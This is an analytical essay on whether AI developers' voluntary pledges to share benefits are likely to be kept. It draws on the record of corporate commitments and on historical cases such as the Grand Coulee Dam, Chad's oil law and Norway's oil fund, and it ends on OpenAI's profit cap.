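Even a completely sincere leader can only answer for what she will do herself. The people who run a country change, and so do the aims of those who stay. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem". Suppose a company's present leaders would certainly pay, but each year there is a 10% chance that people who would not pay replace them. The chance that the present leaders are still in charge after ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which is lower than the 40% in the first example.

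Control of a developer can change hands without anyone acting in bad faith. A founder may die, or shareholders may elect a board that regards the pledge as the founder's personal project. A company that buys the developer will normally have to honour its contracts, but it has no legal duty to keep an unenforceable pledge. The buyer may say, with some justification, that it never promised the public anything. It may also have based the price it paid on being able to keep all the profits.

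A bankrupt company may want to keep its pledge but be unable to. The law requires it to pay its creditors as far as it can, and people who have only an unenforceable pledge are not creditors. Managers who paid those people first would be giving away money owed to lenders and suppliers. A company could go bankrupt even after a windfall, for example if it had borrowed heavily expecting the boom to last.

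A sincere leader who foresees these dangers has a good reason to bind the company to the pledge while she is still in charge. She means to pay anyway, so she gives up little that she wants to keep, and she protects the pledge from her successors. If she refuses, that is some evidence against her sincerity, but it is fairly weak, because a sincere leader may also want the freedom to move the money to a better use.

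### What the resident is owed

The discount measures how likely payment is, not whether anyone is entitled to it. Suppose the company makes its windfall and refuses to pay the residents. One of them complains that the refusal has cost her $20,000. The company's lawyer replies that, given the odds, any sensible person would have valued the pledge at $1,200, so she can't have lost more than that.

It was reasonable for her to value the offer at $1,200 when she was deciding whether it made up for the danger. But the company can't use that figure to answer her complaint, because if it promised her $20,000, it owes her the full amount. A prediction with the same odds would also have been worth $1,200 to her, but it would not have created a debt.

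## How often companies keep their voluntary pledges

People can estimate the chance that a company will keep a pledge by checking how often companies have kept similar ones. This frequency, the *base rate*, doesn't determine what a particular company will do, but it is a starting point that doesn't depend on how sincere the chief executive sounds. The hardest part is deciding which past pledges are similar.

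### Which pledges to compare

Suppose the plant's owner has made 41 promises to the town. He kept the 40 cheap ones, such as sponsoring the football team and repainting the bus shelter. He also promised to replace a leaking tank, which would have cost him a year's profit, and never did. He has kept 98% of his promises overall, but he broke the only expensive one. The clinic is also expensive, so the tank is the better guide, though one case is very little to go on.

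A *reference class is* the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Narrowing the class makes its cases more similar to the new one but leaves fewer of them. There is no formula for choosing the best class, but some features of a past pledge matter more than others.

The cost of keeping a pledge probably matters most, because it is what tempts a company to break its word. Whether outsiders can measure the result also matters. Anyone with access to the share register can check whether a company gave away 5% of its stock, but nobody can prove that it failed to "put people first". If only the company checks the result, it can announce a success and keep quiet about a failure. The type of company matters too, since a famous brand has more to lose from breaking a pledge than an obscure supplier.

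### What sixteen AI companies could show

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each question separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

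The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper is inconsistent about whether Palantir earned no marks or full marks, so the average was either 17% or 23%. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on testing for dangerous abilities (35%).

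The commitment closest to sharing the benefits of AI also averaged 35%. It asked companies to support work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, help train students and workers to prosper from AI, and help citizens understand the technology. Anthropic scored zero on it despite its high total. None of the sixteen companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

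A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept the commitment, though it may still have done so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some companies had also signed commitments that barely applied to them, because they mostly don't develop models.

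A point doesn't prove that a company kept its word either. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them.

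The 53% is therefore not the rate at which companies kept their promises. The detailed scores are more useful because they suggest that companies are more likely to keep pledges that demand less of them. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government beyond what they published.

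### The Seoul commitments and later reviews

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made further commitments, and four more joined later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

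Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and writing one costs a large company very little. The original signatories were supposed to publish theirs by the Paris summit of February 2025. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the twenty companies still had not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, names six with no framework. It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 60% of the companies kept this part of the pledge, or 70% if IBM and Samsung are counted.

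It is much harder to find out whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the frameworks almost never provide for internal audits. Microsoft scored highest on this measure, with 50%, for saying that its wider corporate procedures include them. xAI promised to review its own adherence regularly and scored 10%. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results.

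A July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, a think-tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened some of their earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that the institute's seven reviewers graded nine companies, and none scored higher than Anthropic's C+. The grades are expert opinions of the companies' behaviour, so they cannot be converted into a rate of kept pledges. The other five companies are not necessarily more reliable, since they may have had fewer commitments to weaken.

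### AI pledges that became expensive

Two of the best-known changes concern pledges that would have required a developer to give up computing power or time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

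OpenAI broke up the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. This explains the reorganisation but not what happened to the computing power. The four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that safety research elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. Although the pledge named a percentage, outsiders can't test that argument because only OpenAI has the figures on how it divides up its computing power.

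Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment in its original form. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

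That may well be true, but it was also true in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. The difference was that it now had far more to lose from a pause. Anthropic announced the new policy publicly instead of ignoring the old one, so it is more accurate to say that it withdrew a pledge than that it broke one. This matters little to people exposed to the risk, because they lose the protection either way. Any estimate of how often pledged benefits arrive should therefore count a withdrawn pledge as a failure, even if the company withdrew it openly.

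The Straits Times reports the institute's finding that several companies, including Anthropic, had also gradually reversed their bans on military use. People noticed these examples because something went wrong, so the examples show that pledges that are costly to keep can fail, but not how often they do.

### Chemical plants and carbon targets

Other industries have longer records with voluntary pledges. The American chemical industry's trade association set up Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and public opinion of the industry had collapsed. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not specify how much a company must cut its pollution, members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

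King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made a company improve faster.

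The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. A member could therefore have kept its promise of continuous improvement without the promise changing anything, because companies that promised nothing were improving too. The value of a pledge depends on what the company would have done without it, as well as on whether the company kept it.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. That industry's association could pass its assessments to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often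 use third parties to check compliance.

The rate is easier to estimate for carbon targets, because most have a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions expired in 2020. By the companies' own reports, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets without disclosing the outcome. Finnair was one of these, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By 2020 it had replaced its target with new ones for 2025 and 2045.

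The success rate depends on how one counts the 320 targets for which companies reported no result. Among targets with a reported result, 88% succeeded. If all 320 others failed, the overall rate is 61%. Jiang and colleagues could use other data to calculate outcomes for those of the 320 that set a fixed amount of emissions, and 63% of these would have failed. If the same proportion holds for all 320, the overall success rate is about 72%.

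Companies that missed their targets rarely faced consequences. The media reported on only three of the 88, and the researchers found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings overall. Announcing a target, however, had improved both a company's ratings and its coverage. The three companies in the news had all admitted their failure, and two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, saw their share prices fall by 4% to 6% around the time of the articles. A company that saw this might quietly drop its next target.

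Disclosure rules alone don't seem to solve this problem. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 57% of companies reported meeting their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because companies facing disclosure rules dropped more of their targets. Under public scrutiny, they may prefer dropping a target to missing it. Companies elsewhere may also have claimed successes that nobody checked.

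### Pledges to share with others

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, announced that its members would deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The pledge is hard to test because it doesn't say how much value anyone would receive. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) instead asked whether signing had changed how the companies governed themselves. They read more than 600 documents covering the next two years from the 128 American public companies that had signed.

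Almost 100 of the companies updated their governance guidelines in that time, but hardly any changed their stated purpose, and most reaffirmed in the updated guidelines that shareholders come first. When shareholders of 26 companies proposed ways of carrying out the statement, all 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said explicitly that signing had not required any change. None of the guidelines tied directors' pay to the interests of anyone except shareholders.

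Bebchuk and Tallarita called the statement a public-relations exercise before they did this research, and a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. But *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) also found no evidence that the signatories had acted on the statement. And when a company tells its own shareholders that a pledge requires no change, it more or less admits that the pledge means little.

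The Giving Pledge is more specific and much more expensive. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010, and its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. Like the pledges Anthropic's founders have made about their own stakes, it is unenforceable. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), 256 individuals, couples and families have signed. Only 9 of them had followed through, according to the headline of Lutz's report on the institute's findings, *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge* (2025).

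That headline is misleading, since most signers are still alive and have until their deaths to give. The institute found that of the 43 original American signers still living, only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away half. Of the 22 American signers who had died, 8 (36%) had given at least half, in life or through their wills. The second figure is the fairer test because the deadline has passed for those signers, but it is not final. The institute lists 13 who fell short, which leaves one unaccounted for, and some estates are unsettled. If two more people turn out to have met the pledge, the rate will rise to 45%.

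Under the institute's method, the share a person has given also falls as their fortune grows, because the method divides their gifts by the sum of those gifts and their current wealth. Suppose a woman worth $1 billion gives away half of it on the day she signs, and the rest grows to $2 billion. She has now given only 20%. She promised half of her wealth and still has time to give more, though the result seems harsh. The combined wealth of the original signers who are still billionaires has risen by 283% since 2010, so many of them are falling further behind while giving away large sums.

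The Giving Pledge organisation told Lutz that the institute had relied on incomplete data and left out important forms of giving, including gifts to foundations. The data may be incomplete, since nobody outside a billionaire's family knows exactly what the family owns. But the institute seems to have counted at least some gifts to foundations, because it credited the Arnolds with keeping the pledge although they gave mostly to their own foundation. About 80% of the original signers' $206 billion in gifts has gone to private foundations, so a signer can keep the pledge before the money reaches a working charity. The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and has reason to present the record unfavourably, while the Giving Pledge has reason to defend it.

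### What odds to use

The table sets out how these pledges differ in the respects that matter most.

| Pledge | Could outsiders measure it? | Who checked? | Cost of keeping it | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Partly | Nobody officially; academics later | Mostly low | Unknown |
| Publishing a Seoul safety framework | Yes | METR and others | Low | 60–70% |
| Responsible Care | Hardly | The members themselves | Varied | Unknown; no sign that joining helped |
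| Carbon targets for 2020 | Yes | Mostly the companies themselves | Varied | 61–88% |
| Business Roundtable statement | No | Nobody officially; academics later | Potentially high | Unknown; almost no visible change |
| Giving Pledge, signers who have died | Roughly | Campaigners | Very high | About 36% |

A defensible estimate is that a vague, costly and unmonitored pledge has a 5% to 40% chance of being kept. The upper end is slightly above the record of Giving Pledge signers who have died, who at least had a definite fraction to aim for. The lower end reflects the Business Roundtable statement, but it is above zero because some companies may have done good things that they did not write down. For a specific pledge that somebody outside the company checks, 60% to 85% seems reasonable. This is roughly the range for carbon targets and Seoul frameworks, lowered slightly because companies that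 report their results are more likely to have good ones.

These ranges are judgements, and somewhat different ones would also be defensible. Under the previous section's assumptions about profits and recipients, the lower range makes the $20,000 pledge to each city resident worth between $150 and $1,200. The higher range makes it worth between $1,800 and $2,550, well short of the $5,000 that a resident might want for accepting the danger.

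The evidence for the higher range comes mainly from pledges that were fairly easy to keep. A specific, independently checked pledge to give away a fifth of a very large profit would belong near the bottom of that range, or below it if nobody could punish a breach. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that companies would be more likely to keep such a pledge if a regulator could step in, but this is only one industry, and its pledges were about safety, not about giving away profits.

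Selection effects also distort the record in both directions. Some companies pledge only what they already plan to do, which makes pledges look more reliable than they are. Others sign because they need good publicity, as the dirtier chemical companies may have done. Researchers tend to study famous pledges, and journalists tend to report broken ones. The carbon targets that expired in 2020 were among the first to fall due, so they may be a poor guide to whether companies will keep far more demanding promises for 2050.

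Very few of these pledges were about sharing profits, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. The White House and Seoul commitments were mostly about safety, Responsible Care and the carbon targets were about pollution, and the Business Roundtable never named a sum. Only the signers of the Giving Pledge promised to give away a large part of their fortunes, and they were individuals, not companies with shareholders to answer to. OpenAI's profit cap is the obvious exception, but one company's arrangement can't show how often companies keep such pledges.

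A developer can partly decide which of these records people should judge it by. If it publishes an amount, a date and the name of an outside auditor, its pledge is more like a carbon target than the Business Roundtable statement. Specific pledges may have a better record partly because companies are specific when they already expect to deliver. Even then, specificity would be useful to people exposed to the risk, who could reasonably think a developer less likely to keep its pledge if it had declined to give an amount and a date when asked.

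## What became of benefits promised from earlier risky projects

Statistics on corporate pledges are of little use for judging projects that endanger people now and are supposed to enrich them later. Nuclear power, large dams and oil fields are closer to the case of AI, because their promoters spoke of great public benefits while some people had to live with the danger or lose their homes. Sometimes the benefits never came. In other cases they did, but the people who had borne the risk or the loss saw little of them.

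### Electricity too cheap to meter

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected longer lives and an end to great famines.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* finds no evidence in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion, as defenders of the nuclear industry have argued. Fusion was a secret programme at the time, and the reactors that utilities went on to build used fission. Days after the speech, reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", and he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme a year later, he called it a very long-range prospect.

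It is unclear whether Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was making a promise when he told science writers in 1954 that electricity would become "too cheap to meter". He said in the same speech that a government body ought not to make predictions, but that "as a person, I suffer from no such inhibition". The electricity industry did not welcome the phrase. The president of one utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium had been free, households would still have had to pay for the reactor and the power lines.

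Building the reactors turned out to be the main expense of nuclear power. The US Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their estimates. Two more reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2024, cost over $30 billion against an early estimate of about $14 billion. Nuclear plants still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, so the public did benefit, but it paid ordinary prices for that electricity.

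Nobody withheld the cheap power, because it never existed, and no contract could have created it.

The people living near the plants bore the risk of an accident. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a single accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay. The public had no comparable legal protection if the forecast benefits did not arrive. Customers could also lose money. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a pair of half-built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and customers went on paying for them. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) notes that executives later pleaded guilty to fraud, but for misleading investors about the cost and completion date.

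### Dams, and the people in the valley

By 2000 the world had more than 45,000 large dams, which had cost about $2 trillion. That year the World Commission on Dams, whose members included both builders and opponents of dams, published the first global review of whether they had been worth it. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000), the review found that dams had brought considerable benefits overall, but less electricity, water and flood control than their sponsors had forecast. The World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams report* quotes a passage that says dams had also displaced 40 to 80 million people, a range wide enough to suggest that often nobody had counted.

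The World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000) acknowledges the limits of its evidence. The commission looked at about 1,000 dams, some only briefly, and many had no records from before construction for comparison. Its chairman, Kader Asmal, had authorised a stage of a very large dam as a South African minister. He wrote that he had seen "dam benefits by-pass thirsty adjacent communities en route to the city", as in the example of the clinic built in the capital.

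The US government built the Grand Coulee Dam on the Columbia River in Washington State between 1933 and 1942. The dam brought enormous benefits and is the country's largest hydroelectric plant. But its reservoir flooded land on the Colville and Spokane reservations, and the dam destroyed the salmon runs that both tribes had depended on.

The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Statement for the Record* quotes a December 1933 letter to the Bureau of Reclamation, which was to build the dam, about what "would constitute a reasonable revenue to the Indians for the use of their lands". The Secretary of the Interior endorsed that letter and approved another saying that the project could bear a "reasonable annual rental" for the Spokane Tribe's land and water rights.

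Officials wrote these letters to each other and named no sum, so the government could say it had never promised the tribes anything. Washington State University says the government promised the Colville a share of the revenue and did not pay it. The U.S. Congress' *Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation Grand Coulee Dam Settlement Act* (1994) records the promise only as the tribes' allegation and calls the matter disputed.

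Nothing guaranteed that the tribes would receive the promised revenue, and the federal government that owed it was also responsible for looking after their interests. According to the National Park Service's *Lake Roosevelt*, both tribes relied on the federal Office of Indian Affairs because the Colville had only recently organised a business council and the Spokane had no officially recognised government.

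GAO's *Indian Issues* reports that in 1940 the government paid the Colville $63,000 and the Spokane $4,700 for land used for the Grand Coulee Dam. The Colville filed a claim in 1951. They settled the part covering lost fisheries in 1978 for about $3.3 million, and in 1994 they won $53 million for the past use of their land, plus annual payments starting in 1996. The $53 million is about $1 million for each year from the dam's completion to 1994, while the annual payments for continued use have been at least $14 million. By paying late, the government seems to have paid far less for the first half-century than it would have owed under the later terms.

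The Spokane waited even longer. Their other attempts to win payment failed, and Congress passed a compensation act for them only in December 2019, as the Inlander's *The Spokane Tribe is finally getting compensated for losses* reported. By then, hardly anyone who had fished the river before the dam was still alive to benefit. The act based its terms on the Colville settlement.

### Chad's oil law

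Unlike the Grand Coulee tribes, the people of Chad had a law setting aside money for them, and the other parties to the agreement included the World Bank and one of the richest oil companies.

In the late 1990s, a consortium led by ExxonMobil wanted to pump oil from Chad, one of the world's poorest countries, through a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres across Cameroon to the sea. People near the wells and the pipeline faced spills and the loss of land. Campaigners also warned that the oil money, which was the project's promised benefit, would endanger the whole population by feeding corruption and civil war.

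The companies would not go ahead without a development bank as partner. On its *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project* web page, the World Bank raised the question of how anyone could be certain that the oil revenue would be used wisely, and answered that Chad had "taken unusual steps to target most of the oil revenues to poverty reduction".

Those steps were a law, usually dated to 1999, and a set of controls around it. They were far more elaborate than anything an AI company has offered. Out of every $100 in royalties, $10 would go into a fund for future generations, $4.50 to the oil region, $72 to "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads, and the remaining $13.50 to the general budget. The consortium would pay the money into an escrow account in London, and a committee that included civil society representatives would review the spending.

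The oil began to flow in 2003, sooner than expected, and the price rose sharply. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), the government's annual revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to over $2 billion in 2008. On 29 December 2005, Chad amended the law without the Bank's agreement. It abolished the fund for future generations, used its $36 million to cover the deficit, and added security to the priority sectors.

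Within about a week, the Bank suspended some $124 million of aid, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reported, and froze government withdrawals from the escrow account. But the consortium stopped paying into the account for a time, at Chad's request and with the lenders' permission. Someone involved told the evaluators that the safeguard on the revenue had turned out to be flimsy.

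In July 2006 Chad agreed to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors. It spent about 58% on them in 2007, after a sharp rise in military spending. In September 2008, at the World Bank's request, Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed on the pipeline loans, equal to about twelve days of its revenue that year, and the Bank withdrew from the project. The Bank's leverage had stayed roughly the same size while the money it was meant to control had grown almost twentyfold.

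The lenders and oil companies did better. The escrow account's immediate purpose was to make sure that Chad repaid its lenders, and Chad repaid the Bank in full. The companies kept their terms "essentially intact" through the 2008 peak in the oil price, according to *Lessons of the Chad Cameroon Pipeline Financing*. The poor were not party to any contract and could not stop parliament from amending the law that was supposedly written for them.

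The evaluators rated the programme's outcome unsatisfactory. Corruption, the rule of law, and infant and child mortality all got worse, though more people had clean water and more children were in primary school. Chad's government blamed the war in neighbouring Darfur and rebels who attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008, and a government that fears for its survival will probably break many promises. The safeguards did some good. The evaluators, who work for the World Bank Group but criticised its performance, thought that the companies would have built the pipeline even without the programme. Less money would then have gone to the priority sectors, and the environment would have had weaker protection.

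### What 2,062 projects can add

Disappointing projects are easy to cherry-pick, so a large sample is better evidence. Flyvbjerg and Bester collected data on 2,062 public projects in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013, including dams, power plants, railways, roads and tunnels. They compared the costs and benefits that planners forecast when they decided to build with the actual costs and benefits.

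Every type of project cost more than forecast on average, including 24% more for roads and 85% more for dams. Railways cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers. On those averages, a railway that planners expected to produce $2 of benefit per dollar spent would produce about 94 cents.

Across all types, however, benefits came to 94% of the forecast, which Flyvbjerg and Bester concede is "surprisingly good". The problem was mostly cost overruns, which still matter to anyone promised a share of profits. Suppose a promoter expects to spend $100 million and earn $150 million, and pledges half of the $50 million surplus to the neighbours. If earnings reach 94% of the forecast and costs run over by 24%, the surplus is $17 million and the neighbours get $8.5 million instead of $25 million. If costs run over by 85%, as with the average dam, they exceed earnings and the neighbours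 get nothing.

Flyvbjerg and Bester attribute the errors partly to optimism and partly to what they call strategic misrepresentation, deliberately making a project look better than it is. ENR's *Misrepresentation drives projects* puts more emphasis on misrepresentation. It quotes a traffic forecaster who said that ministers pressure their advisers, who pressure the consultants, until the forecasts "get 'talked up'".

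Even honest forecasts could produce the same pattern. If officials approve only the projects that look best on paper, they will tend to pick those whose forecasts happened to be too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Bester admit that their data may contain this bias. It would presumably affect AI companies too, since the people who start them and stay are likely to be those who expect the most from the technology.

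The data have other weaknesses. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects had figures for both costs and benefits, and the benefit figures mostly cover the first year. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects with a poor first year rarely catch up. Five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, passenger numbers were still 45% of the forecast for the opening year.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners are often lucky not to know what they are getting into. As Sunstein explains in *Albert Hirschman's Hiding Hand*, Hirschman thought that a "Hiding Hand" conceals obstacles that would have stopped planners from starting, and that once they have started, they find solutions nobody had foreseen either. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg (2016) tested whether unexpected benefits usually outweigh unexpected costs. He found that they do not and concluded that ignorance mainly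 leads people to start projects they should have left alone.

*Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) called this test a straw man because it ignores a project's benefits over its whole life. It found that the Hiding Hand prevailed in a sample of 161 World Bank projects. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) found that 75% of the projects it studied did better than expected and 25% failed. It attributed gains of about $11.3 billion and losses of $2.3 billion to the Hiding Hand.

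This is good evidence against assuming that big projects usually disappoint. It is consistent with the finding that dams run far over budget, since the electricity may be worth even more than the overrun. Dams that the World Bank agrees to finance may also be better than most.

But both sides are arguing about whether a project's total benefits exceed its total costs, and a dam can produce large net benefits while the people it displaced get nothing, as Grand Coulee did for decades. Hirschman's argument also works better for planners than for the people exposed to a risk. A planner who has underestimated the rock in a tunnel can look for another way through, but people killed by an unforeseen disaster cannot benefit from anyone's later ingenuity. Relying on ignorance is therefore much riskier when the hidden obstacle might be fatal.

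### Norway's oil and the polio vaccine

Norway found a large oil field in the North Sea in 1969. Two years later a parliamentary committee set out ten principles, including national control of the industry, meant to ensure that the oil benefited the whole country. The government set up a state oil company in 1972 and later taxed oil profits at a combined rate of 78%. In 1990 parliament created a fund to save the revenue, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. By 2025 the fund was worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person in Norway.

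Norway's oil fund supports the national budget and, unlike Alaska's, pays no dividend to individuals. Norwegians cannot sue for a share. A guideline limits how much the government should withdraw each year, though parliament could drop it by an ordinary vote. Norway's formal safeguards are therefore weaker than Chad's were, but they have lasted much longer.

The people who took the greatest risks did not automatically share in this success. In 1980 an offshore platform capsized and killed 123 workers. Divers who worked on the early fields suffered lasting injuries. Some had to take Norway to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2013 that the state had not made sure they knew enough about the dangers. People outside Norway who suffer from the warming caused by its oil have no claim on the fund.

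In 1954, American parents let doctors inject more than 600,000 schoolchildren with either Jonas Salk's polio vaccine or a placebo. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for the trial. The charity also ordered about $9 million worth of vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked, so that free injections could be offered if the trial succeeded. When a television interviewer asked Salk who owned the patent, he answered, "Well, the people, I would say."

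In April 1955, soon after the polio vaccine went on general release, batches from one manufacturer were found to contain live virus. They paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. A jury later held the manufacturer liable though not negligent, so some of the injured received compensation. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 1,000 in 1962. The gains reached poor districts more slowly, but the companies could not take immunity back from a child who had it, and each immune child made it a little harder for the virus to reach others.

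### What made the difference

The table separates the two failures. In its last column, control means the power to decide who would get the benefit once it existed.

| Project | Did the benefit arise? | Did the people at risk share in it? | Who controlled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap nuclear power | No; ordinary electricity did | As paying customers | Utilities and their regulators |
| Grand Coulee Dam | Yes | The Colville after about 60 years, the Spokane after about 80 | The federal government |
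| Chad's oil | Yes, far more than expected | Only in part | Chad's government |
| Norway's oil | Yes | Most Norwegians did; injured divers had to fight for redress | An elected parliament |
| Polio vaccine | Yes | Mostly, the poor later than others | Nobody, once a child was immune |

Existing institutions seem to have mattered a great deal. Norway had competitive elections, independent courts and a working tax office before it had any oil. Chad had been through years of civil war and had held its first multiparty presidential election only in 1996. The World Bank tried to strengthen Chad's administration while the consortium built the pipeline, but the pipeline was finished first.

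It also helped to decide, before the money arrived, who would control it. Norway did this with its taxes and its state company, and the polio charity did it by ordering vaccine in advance. But Chad had its law in place four years before the oil, and the early rule was not enough because the government could change it and wanted the money. A company that can amend its own benefit policy is in a similar position, even if it writes the policy long before it has any profits.

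The vaccine needed less protection because its benefit spread without anyone having to decide again to share it. Some benefits of AI could spread the same way, such as a published mathematical proof or a drug that any manufacturer may copy. Access to a model on a company's servers and money in a fund the company owns are more like Chad's oil revenue, because the company can cut them off.

Five cases cannot show how much each of these factors matters. These five are well known because they went conspicuously well or badly, and someone who chose five others might reach a different conclusion. The explanations also overlap. Norway was also richer, more peaceful and much better educated than Chad, and any of these could account for part of the difference.

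These few cases are still enough to show that a law and an escrow account don't always suffice (Chad) and that people can benefit from what they can't personally enforce (Norway). Neither case is much of a guide to a risk of extinction. The Colville collected a late payment, but extinction would leave nobody to collect one.

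## OpenAI's profit cap and its duty to humanity

Like Chad's oil law, OpenAI's profit cap specified who would get the money years before there was any. In 2019 the company limited what its investors could earn and assigned everything above the limit to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity. This commitment was much firmer than most of what AI leaders have said about sharing, because investors accepted the limit as a condition of investing. In October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion, OpenAI abolished the cap and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead.

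### A charity that needed investors

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit research company that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would build value for everyone, not for shareholders, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, who included Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later said it had raised $137 million in cash and at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts. It is unclear whether the backers failed to deliver the rest or OpenAI changed course before asking for it.

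OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary looks after another person's affairs and must put that person's interests first, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance. The charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, but the charter does not mention a sum of money. OpenAI also committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

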